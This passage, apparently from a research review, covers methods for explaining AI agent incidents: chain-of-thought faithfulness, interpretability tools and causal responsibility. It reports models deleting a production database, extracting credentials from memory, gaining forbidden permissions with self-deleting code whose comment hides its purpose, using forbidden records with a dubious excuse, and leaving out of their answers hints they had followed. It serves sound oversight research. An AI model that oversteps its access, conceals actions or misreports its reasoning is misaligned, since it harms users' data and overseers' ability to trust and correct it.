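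The disclosure rates appear to include runs where the model had kept the item on the list, so there was no omission to explain. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from the other runs, its rate for plausible reasons would be 63% instead of 35%. The same correction barely changes the rates for extreme reasons. The models also may not always have been able to see the inserted sentence when asked to explain, though at least one could, because its answer described the hidden text in detail. If the software had removed the sentence, a false explanation would show a lack of information, not concealment. Either way, the person asking gets a fluent answer that leaves out the cause.

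Recorded reasoning often contains what the final answer omits. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave reasoning models hints and checked whether they acknowledged them. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. The numbers depend on the grader, since two automatic graders put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%. But the gap between reasoning and answers is far larger than that disagreement, so an investigator should request the original reasoning before questioning the agent.

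A model's answer is easier to test if an analyst asks what change to the input would have altered its decision, rather than asking for a reason. The analyst can then make that change and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing edits that changed their decisions. Prompts that guided the model with a rationale produced smaller edits that fit human explanations better but changed the decision less often.

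### Does the chain of thought mention what mattered?

A model's chain of thought may not show what influenced the model, and the action may not follow from it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the link from influences to stated reasoning and the link from stated reasoning to action as separate, each with its own limits.

The usual test of the first link plants a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version. The researchers pick questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. The score is

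acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning credits the hint / all switched answers

Because the model was right before and the questions are open-ended, it is unlikely to have reached the hinted answer by chance.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports a related test on 11 models, using 60 difficult science questions per model. A simple hint gave a wrong answer in data surrounding the question. A complex hint gave a rule that the model had to work through to find the wrong answer. The measure was how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint.

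With simple hints, this measure ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints but nearly always disclosed them. Emmons and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemini models in 2025. They argued that when a model can't do a calculation in a single pass through its network, it has to write down the steps, where people can read them.

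The experiment can't distinguish models that failed to work out a complex hint from models that worked it out and declined to follow it. Most models in the panel needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly needed it. Models often described following a hint even when they could have decoded it without written reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit, and warn that further training could remove it.

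Many consequential actions resemble the simple hint more than the complex one. The refund agent can go from a memory of well-rated refunds to a new refund without any calculation, so it doesn't need to mention the memory. At PocketOS, finding a token and constructing a valid command took several steps, some of which should be visible in the log. But the agent might not have needed any written reasoning to treat deletion as an acceptable fix. The chain of thought is therefore probably a better guide to how an agent carried out an action than to why it favoured that action.

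Earlier results were mostly discouraging. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that cues in a prompt could shift a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when reasoning models relied on hints, they mentioned them less than 20% of the time. Training may be part of the reason. Dhoot and colleagues compared four training stages of an open model, OLMo-3. After training on example responses, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it was giving in. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct a justification and present the hinted answer as its own.

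*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced it. For example, a hint may lead a model to look for arguments that support one answer, and those arguments may then determine what it does. This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that a hint can bias many small steps. Such reasoning gives someone investigating an incident an accurate but incomplete account, because it omits the hint, which may be what the company needs to change.

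Some of a model's computation may also never appear in the text it writes. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports invisible reasoning in ordinary pretrained models that nobody had trained to hide it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points to tasks where models do better after writing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, which suggests that the extra processing helps whatever the text contains. The paper recommends judging faithfulness task by task.

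Researchers have tested faithfulness less on agent tasks than on questions with short answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) excludes long agent tasks from its conclusions because even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete them reliably. Developers' reports don't make up for this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness tests, in different forms, but that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set.

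### Does the action follow the reasoning?

Researchers test whether an action depends on the reasoning before it by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or replacing it. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues found that answers often stayed the same after such changes, so those answers did not depend on the written reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi ran similar tests on an agent whose task was hard to do without reasoning.

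In the experiment, the agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. It sometimes received a message that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked, so it had to work out the current state from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted locked files, compared with between 1.4% and 2.3% with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% without reasoning to between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

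The content of the reasoning mattered. Rows of dots of the same length, reasoning written for another run, and even an accurate table of the locks did not produce the same benefit. In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, and the agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. In this task, the reasoning was therefore a good guide to the action.

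The agent's reasoning also helped to explain particular mistakes. In 75 cases, an unlocked file became locked just before the agent's next command. Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 21 of them. Each time, its reasoning had concluded that the file was unlocked, and the same file had changed earlier in the run. This suggested that the agent was confusing the new message with an old one. When the researchers labelled each message with its place in the sequence, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh comparison on the same cases. This supported the explanation, although half of the errors remained.

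Questioning the agent about the locks was less informative. When it acted without reasoning, its answer about whether a file was locked depended on different parts of the prompt than its command did, and it could still issue an unsafe command after being given an accurate account of the locks. An agent may therefore state a fact correctly even though that fact had little influence on what it did.

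These were small models in an artificial task where success required tracking changes. Reasoning about motives may work differently. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments, for instance, sentences about self-preservation had very little measurable effect on the outcome.

### Explanations by another model

Some developers attach a separate language model to an agent to describe its actions to the people in charge. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tests this with an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and raises, lowers or holds generation. The agent, which is not itself a language model, keeps a numerical estimate of demand and uses a planner to score the possible actions.

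The researchers picked 20 misdirected actions for each of three explainers, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini. An action counted as misdirected if demand then moved the opposite way and the planner had given a better score to an action in that direction. The explainer received the agent's old and new estimates, the latest reading, the forecast, the gap between the forecast and the agent's expected next estimate, and the action, but not the planner's scores. It had to explain in one sentence why the agent had chosen the action, which the prompt presented as a deliberate choice.

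GPT-4o and Claude each justified the action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. In one case, the agent cut generation when demand was 49,840 megawatts and the forecast was 50,210. Claude explained that the agent was anticipating "a softer next-hour load relative to current generation", but the forecast was higher than current demand, and the prompt contained no figure for current generation.

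The prompt asked the models for a reason, so the result partly measures how well they followed instructions. Raval and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not try a neutral question such as whether the action fitted the data. They also did not record exactly how they chose the cases, which all came from about eight days of data. The rates of 80% to 95% therefore apply to this prompt and sample, but they are still a good reason not to treat a confident explanation as evidence that an action was sensible.

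No explainer could have given the full reason, because the planner's scores were missing. The agent was supposed to pick the action with the best score, but it passed over a better one, and the paper does not explain why. An investigator would need to examine the planner, which might have a bug.

In a second test, Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to the agent's readings for 10 steps. None of the 30 explanations mentioned a problem. The agent's average error was already about 400 megawatts, so the change may have been too small to notice. Nobody checked whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected it. The example still shows how an explanation can accurately describe an agent's estimate when the estimate is wrong.

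### Attribution graphs

All these accounts are text, and researchers can check them against the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer. Many methods first use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each list from a small number of recurring patterns called features. Researchers name a feature from the passages where it is most active, so a label such as "security bypass" is an interpretation.

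An attribution graph maps how features contributed to one particular output. To build one, an analyst:

1. Runs the model on the exact text that preceded the output and records which features are active at each token.
2. Uses gradients to estimate how much each feature affected later features and the output.
3. Drops the weak links and groups features that seem to play the same role.
4. Interprets the remaining paths and tests them, for instance by suppressing a feature and running the model again.

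The method doesn't always produce an answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of those prompts were short, and the figure measures the researchers' satisfaction, not accuracy. Interpreting the features by hand also takes time. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated that step by grouping features according to what activates them and what they affect, then having a language model describe each group. In Llama 3.1 8B, the system found groups of features responsible for a harmful answer to a jailbreak.

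A graph of a model's computation can contradict the model's own account. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes cases from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the model wrote plausible reasoning for an answer it had been given. The graphs showed that a different computation had produced the answer, and nothing in the text revealed this.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) also uses a graph to explain an odd step by an agent. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The transcript alone doesn't show whether it misread the result, corrected it or ignored it. The graph showed that features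 for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the question, and that these influenced its reply more than the features for the tool's 92 did. The model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that more than on the tool.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simpler tool that tests whether activations contain a particular kind of information. For example, to test whether a model represents its situation as a test, an analyst can average its activations over prompts that mention a test and subtract the average over matching prompts that don't. The difference is a direction, and new activations score higher the closer they lie to it. Anthropic tried this in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) and found the probe noisy and only weakly correlated with another method. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model used the information it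 detects.

Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations influences its behavior by adding that direction and resampling. Anthropic took coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, cut them off just before the action, and continued them with various directions added. Directions for calm, positive emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. Directions for frustration, paranoia or caution did the opposite. These results are averages over many sessions, so they don't explain any single destructive action.

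One of Anthropic's case studies is closer to PocketOS. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the necessary credentials were missing. When the model reported this, the user answered, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for tokens and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. Features for security risks and one for persisting after failure were active as it did so.

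Steering on the same transcript complicated the conclusion that the model recognised the risk and went ahead anyway. Suppressing a feature for unsafe code reduced the search for credentials because the model kept to ordinary methods, and strengthening the feature also reduced the search because the model refused to continue. An active feature can therefore help lead to an action and also help restrain it. Anthropic had the weights, the transcript and every tool described here, but could only speculate that the drive to achieve the user's goal had outweighed the risk.

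### Activations put into words

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences. One language model, the verbalizer V, turns an activation h into a description. Another, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so a description earns a better score if it contains the information needed to rebuild the activation. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Nothing in the formula requires the descriptions to be true, and they often include false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and so were claims that recurred over several tokens.

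In the arithmetic case, the descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance, and the attribution graph then supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

Anthropic used an earlier form of the verbalizer to check statements that Mythos Preview made while working. In one session, the model gained permissions it was not supposed to have by inserting code into a configuration file. It designed the code to delete itself and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. As it ran the cleanup, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Both findings cast doubt on the comment, but they depend on interpretation,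 and the system card reports no steering experiment on this transcript to show whether the model ran the cleanup to conceal what it had done. The reason given in the comment could also have been partly true.

In another session, the model was told not to read certain database records. It ran a search that was too broad, saw the answer to its task, and submitted it without disclosing where the answer came from. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which supports its claim that the search was an accident. But features for rationalising theft became active when it later reasoned that it had acted unintentionally, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the excuse was somewhat disingenuous. Both readings could be right, because the model deliberately used an answer it may have found by accident.

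### Long runs and closed models

These methods become harder to apply as runs get longer. An attribution graph covers one output, often a single token, while a command contains many tokens and may follow dozens of earlier steps. If the strongest influence is a sentence the agent wrote ten steps earlier, the analyst has to build another graph for that sentence. A verbalizer describes the activation at one token and one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from a transcript to look for signs that the model recognised a test. In a long run, an analyst who chooses freely which tokens to read can easily find some that support a preferred explanation, so it is better to choose the tokens in advance. Anthropic did something similar in one analysis by reading the token just before each of the model's replies.

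All of these methods require access to the model's activations, which Crane did not have. Anthropic could check the confession this way if it had the exact text of the run, because running the same model on the same text reproduces the activations almost exactly. It has since used follow-up questions and activations to examine security incidents involving its own models. Outsiders can apply the methods to open models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for several. But running the PocketOS transcript through an open model would not recover the activations of the agent that deleted the database, because that agent ran on a different model.

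## Which step or party caused the harm?

Even if resampling proved that the credential error led the PocketOS agent to send the volumeDelete command, Crane and Railway could still argue about what caused the data loss. That question is about an outcome rather than the agent's action, so the possible causes include what every agent, person and company involved did or failed to do.

Engineers who debug agents usually look for the one step where a failed run went wrong. Theories of actual causation also allow a failure to have several causes at once, and allow inaction to be a cause.

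### The decisive step

Many agent systems are teams in which one agent plans and others search, write code or check results. Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible when such a team fails its task. It does not cover the refund agent, whose run contained no failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced failure attribution as a task, along with Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems.

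On the usual definition, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have rescued the run. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one,

decisive step = smallest t for which Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead picks the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 3, and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors approves it at step 5. Correcting either step would rescue the run, so the rescue definition picks step 3, the earlier of the two. But the verifier could still have caught the error after step 3, so failure became inevitable only at step 5, and Chen and colleagues hold the verifier responsible. Without a verifier, both definitions would pick step 3.

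At PocketOS, the data would have survived if the agent had asked Crane for help instead of searching for a token, so under the rescue definition, the search or an earlier step caused the harm. But the deletion became inevitable only when the agent sent the command. A developer who wants to change the agent's habits needs to know about the search, while someone deciding where to put a confirmation prompt needs to know about the command.

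Both definitions are hard to apply. A corrected run might succeed six times out of ten, and a yes-or-no label doesn't record that. "Inevitable" is also unclear, since a verifier may catch only some errors. Chen and colleagues deal with this by asking which component had the explicit job of catching the error, so their labels depend partly on how jobs were assigned.

### How often do models find it?

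The best methods that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Incomplete logs were part of the problem. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably identify the decisive step in at least 21% of its 184 failed runs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete inputs and a working copy of each system. A debugging agent given the full records found the responsible agent in 65.9% of runs and the decisive step in 30.3%, compared with 54% and 17% without the inputs and the system description. When it could also rerun the system from suspected steps, it found the decisive step in 33.3% of runs, or about seven more.

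The experts who labelled TraceElephant also disagreed at first. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They settled uncertain cases by discussion, so an expert might have defended some of the debugger's answers that were marked wrong.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach, CHIEF, which turns the log into a graph of causes. CHIEF splits the run into subtasks and links steps that pass information to each other. A language model describes what success would look like for each subtask. The method then works backwards to flag steps that fell short, and removes from consideration any step that inherited its error from an earlier one or whose error a later step repaired.

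EMFA, introduced in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It picks up to four candidate steps and, without rerunning anything, asks a language model whether fixing each one would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues point out that this approach matches how Who&When was labeled, by expert judgment.

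The table gives accuracy on Who&When, first for the agent and then for the step. The first three rows come from Liao and colleagues. The rest come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer commercial models with a direct prompt.

| Method | Longer, hand-built runs | Shorter, generated runs |
|---|---|---|
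| Single prompt, earlier models | 48%, 5% | 60%, 16% |
| CHIEF | 72%, 29% | 69%, 46% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74%, 33% | 67%, 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt | 79%, 39% | 62%, 46% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 82%, 36% | 67%, 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | 68%, 36% | 65%, 52% |

(CHIEF's own paper reports higher figures, including 52% for finding the decisive step in the shorter runs.) By late 2026, then, a direct prompt to a strong model did about as well as an elaborate method built on an older model. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test set of only 28 longer runs and 63 shorter ones, so the three commercial models in the table never differ by more than about four runs. Even the best of them missed the decisive step in roughly half of the shorter runs and three fifths of the longer ones.

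Zheng and colleagues then asked whether small open models fail to locate the step or only fail to report it. They trained a linear probe to identify the labelled step from a model's activations as it processed the log. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the shorter runs, the probe was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They also strengthened the link between the parts of the network that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%.

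Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain the answer but don't express it. However, unlike the prompted models, the probe learned from labelled runs, so it may partly have learned where annotators tend to place the fault. The activations also come from the model reading the log, not from the agent that failed.

All these scores depend on each failure having one right answer. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) criticises most attribution methods for assuming a single cause and a single effect. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) found that in 58.7% of Who&When runs, a verifier or orchestrator other than the labelled culprit stayed silent through the decisive error. Some of these agents may have been unable to notice the error, but a method that names only one culprit cannot also report that another agent should have caught it.

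### Where the but-for test fails

The traditional test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works for many accidents but goes wrong in three kinds of case:

- **Two sufficient causes.** Agents A and B each order a warehouse robot to speed up, and either order is enough to make it hit someone. Without A's order, B's would have caused the collision, and the reverse is also true. The test therefore clears both.
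- **Pre-emption.** Agent A deletes a database at 10:00. Agent B had scheduled a clean-up job that would have deleted it at 10:05, but by then there is nothing left to delete. Without A's command the database would still have been gone by 10:05, so the test clears A, whose command deleted it.
- **Omission.** A supervisor agent is supposed to halt the robot when someone walks in, and it doesn't. The test correctly names the supervisor, but it also names every other agent and person who could have halted the robot and did not.

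Leave-one-out scoring, and reruns with one command removed, would also clear both A and B of the collision.

### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The analyst first writes a structural model, with one equation for how each variable depends on the others. For the two orders, the model is

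Y = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1, and otherwise Y = 0

where A and B record whether each agent gave its order and Y records the collision. A set of events X is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events in X and the outcome all happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, W, such that changing X while holding W at the values it actually had prevents the outcome. W can be empty.
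3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

If only A is set to 0, B is still 1, so the collision still happens, and holding B at its actual value makes no difference. A's order alone therefore fails the test, and B's fails in the same way. Setting both to 0 prevents the collision, and neither can be left out, so the two orders together are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause in this sense.

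W, the set of facts held fixed, matters in cases of pre-emption. If the analyst removes only A's command, the database is still deleted, because B's job runs and deletes it. But B's job actually deleted nothing. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes A's command, the database stays intact, so A's command is a cause. B's job is not a cause under any choice of W, because A's command had already deleted the database.

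The definition alone does not solve the problem with omissions, because every bystander's failure to halt the robot also meets the three conditions. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that equations are not enough and added a theory of defaults, meaning what normally happens. A supervisor's silence can then stand out as a cause because supervisors normally halt the robot, while nobody expects an accounting agent to do so. What is normal for a new kind of agent is often unclear, and the parties to a dispute have good reason to disagree about it.

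The analyst also chooses the model's variables and equations, and a different choice can change which event counts as the cause. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and claims only that a definition can be useful.

### Degrees of responsibility

An actual cause either is one or is not, but people often want to know how much each party contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a number between 0 and 1:

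degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event in question. In the collision, the analyst has to cancel B's order before A's makes a difference, so k is 1 and A's degree is 1/2. B's is also 1/2. With the 2015 definition, the same number is 1 divided by the combined size of X and W, which here is 1/(2 + 0).

Chockler and Halpern illustrate degrees of responsibility with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

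| Case | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders, either enough | none | 1/2 each |
| Two orders, both needed | both | 1 each |
| A deletes before B's job runs | none | A 1/2, B 0 |
| Vote won 6–5 | each winning vote | 1 each |
| Vote won 11–0 | none | 1/6 each |

These degrees are not shares and need not add up to 1, which limits their use in the PocketOS dispute. The agent's command, a token that allowed deletion, and an interface that deleted immediately were all necessary, so each gets a degree of 1. The calculation confirms that both sides contributed but does not determine which should have behaved differently.

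Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked participants to rate the responsibility of group members in a triangle-counting game. A version of the Chockler–Halpern model predicted the ratings better than a simple counterfactual model did.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as roughly the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew. Suppose agent A thought there was an 80% chance that B would also order the robot to speed up. Its degree of blame is then 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. This is difficult to apply to a language model because it is unclear where the 80% would come from.

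An insurer who has to divide a loss may prefer numbers that add up. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use Shapley values. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Car 1 would have had an 80% chance of stopping and car 2 a 40% chance. The payoff v(S) is the probability of a crash when the cars in S do what they did and the others do their best to avoid one:

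- v(both) = 1
- v(car 1) = 0.6, since car 2 brakes and fails to stop 60% of the time
- v(car 2) = 0.2
- v(neither) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

Car 1's score is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64, and car 2's is 0.24. The scores add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because a 12% risk of a crash would have remained even if both cars had braked. Car 1 scores higher because it had the better chance of preventing the crash.

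In the warehouse, Shapley values give A and B 1/2 each whether either order alone was enough to cause the collision or both were needed. The Chockler–Halpern degree distinguishes these cases. The difference matters to a company deciding what to fix, because blocking one order prevents the collision only if both were needed.

### Causes with signed evidence

All these calculations rely on an accurate record, which someone may have a reason to alter when money is at stake. Du and Chen's system, Audita, combines a tamper-evident record with the Halpern–Pearl calculation. They designed it for fleets of machines that AI agents command.

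Every message between agents carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and a statement of the effect it is meant to have. At regular intervals, a recorder seals the messages under a cryptographic summary that would no longer match if anyone changed or removed one. After an incident, Audita:

1. Traces the citations back from the harm and keeps only messages that pass verification.
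2. Drops every command whose intended effect never occurred or never reached the harm. Du and Chen call this the production gate.
3. Finds the minimal sets of causes among the remaining messages and grades each by 1/(|X| + |W|). Each agent gets the highest grade of any message it sent. A missing message counts as a candidate if a registered duty required it.
4. Reruns the incident without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin.

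The gate handles pre-emption before grading. In the database example, it would drop B's clean-up job, so A's command would get a grade of 1 instead of 1/2. It can also distinguish between incidents with identical transcripts, which a method that uses only the messages cannot do. For example, if both agents order the robot to speed up but a lock on one actuator stops B's order from taking effect, A alone is the cause.

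Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions. The system must be exactly replayable, with fixed model weights and random seeds. All influence between agents must pass through the recorded channel. The third assumption is that no one has stolen a signing key, although the people and agents who hold the keys may act maliciously in any way.

Most companies that rent a commercial model cannot meet the first assumption, so they would have to use repeated runs instead of the exact check. With 100 runs on each side and a 5% risk of error, the statistical rule requires the measured risk to fall by about 30 percentage points more than the chosen margin. Removing the refund agent's memory lowers the refund rate by 37 points, so it would typically pass only with a margin of 7 points or less.

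Du and Chen tested the second assumption by leaving 31% of the coordination between agents unrecorded. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, on a scale where 1 is full responsibility, but did not overstate anyone else's.

### Results on maths problems and simulated accidents

The first test used teams of language models solving GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that had to combine the solvers' answers by a declared rule, and a verifier. Du and Chen inserted faults and examined 145 incidents. In 138 of them, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes. This partly follows from the set-up, because the aggregator counts as a cause whenever it breaks a duty that would have prevented the error.

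They measured error as the total distance between the reported degrees of responsibility and the true ones, so lower is better:

| Method | Maths teams | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model naming a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |

(The figure of 0.159 is for the version that does not see the correct answers to the maths problems.)

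The comparison favours Audita because the true degrees of responsibility come from the same definitions and duties that Audita uses, and because a method that identifies only one culprit can't match a true score that has two. On the smallest model tested, Shapley values did better than Audita, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark of robot accidents simulated without physical robots, which includes sufficient causes, pre-emption and omissions. They drew the structures from 42 public accident records, except for the cases with two independently sufficient causes, which none of the records contained. Audita's score of zero was checked against separate code for the same definitions, so it is good evidence that the program computes those definitions correctly, but not that they match what a court or a victim would call responsibility.

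Two other results are more useful as warnings about language-model judges. On 300 accidents that no agent had caused, the judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer, while Audita never named one. In another set of 74 accidents, a worker was hit during maintenance because a supervisor had not issued a required halt. Judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed the supervisor as a candidate.

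Audita loses its advantage when nobody can rerun the system. On the static logs of Who&When, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8% of the time and the right step 32.1% of the time, about the same as ordinary judges using the same model. The exact search also slows down as the number of interacting candidates grows, taking about a second with 8 and 62 seconds with 14.

### True causes that did nothing wrong

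A malicious agent with a valid key can make an innocent agent a cause of harm. Suppose that when the victim sends its usual message, the attacker issues a dangerous command and cites that message, and otherwise behaves normally. The victim sends a routine update and the attacker triggers a collision, all with valid signatures. If Audita reruns the incident without the victim's message, the attacker behaves normally and there is no collision. The replay therefore shows that the victim is a but-for cause of the collision, with a degree of 1.

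Du and Chen also describe a subtler attack. At first, a collision would happen whatever the victim did, because the attacker plans to send a second robot through the same corridor. The attacker then changes its plan and keeps that robot away. This change makes the collision depend on the victim's routine command, although the change is harmless in itself and is not a cause of the collision.

Improving the record can't stop these attacks, because the causal claims about the victim are true. Audita therefore reports involvement, which is the degree of responsibility, separately from culpability. An agent is culpable only if it was involved and breached a duty. The breach has to show in the agent's own signed messages or in its failure to send a required one, not in what another agent says about it. In 600 simulated attacks of these two kinds, the victim's involvement was always 1, and Audita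 never found the victim culpable.

Audita can also identify who framed the victim. It compares a suspected attacker's conduct with a reference policy registered in advance, and checks whether the harm would no longer depend on the victim if the suspect had followed that policy. If so, Audita identifies the suspect as the attacker and grades the suspect's part in the framing.

A drawback of this separation is that a solver that follows every rule, reasons consistently and still gets the wrong answer is involved but not culpable, even if its mistake caused the harm. Du and Chen prove that no rule based on the record alone can clear all dutiful conduct and also catch every harmful mistake. Doing both would require knowing the right answer to every task.

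The verdict therefore depends heavily on the duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the duty standard, culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Each duty also has to be precise enough for a program to check. The PocketOS agent had a rule against running destructive git commands unless asked, but a program could not decide whether deleting a cloud volume breaks that rule.

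### Did the agent act towards the outcome?

People judge harm differently if someone brought it about on purpose. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a way to look for evidence of this in a recorded run, by comparing the agent's policy with the best and worst it could have done. For a given outcome, such as hitting a pedestrian, the analyst calculates three probabilities from each situation in the run: the highest that any policy could achieve, the lowest, and the one under the agent's own policy. Then

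scope of agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (agent's own − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose a car's chance of hitting a pedestrian could have been anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on how it drove, and its policy gave 30%. Its scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.25. On sheet ice, the range might be 85% to 95%. The scope would then be only 0.1, and the quotient would mean little because the car could hardly have affected the result.

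*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) sets a minimum scope of agency and two thresholds for the quotient. A quotient above the upper threshold is evidence that the agent acted towards the outcome, and one below the lower threshold is evidence that it did not. If the quotient is between the two, or the scope is too small, the method generates similar scenarios, such as the same approach on a dry road, and averages the results over them. If the average is still inconclusive, the method reports insufficient evidence. The extra scenarios add data, but they shift the question from what the car was doing on this occasion towards how it usually drives.

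The refund agent could have issued a refund every time or never, so its scope is 1 and its quotient is 0.40. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, for example, the quotient would fall between them and the result would be inconclusive. For most language-model agents, an analyst could not calculate the quotient at all, because that requires a model of the environment that gives the best and worst possible policies.

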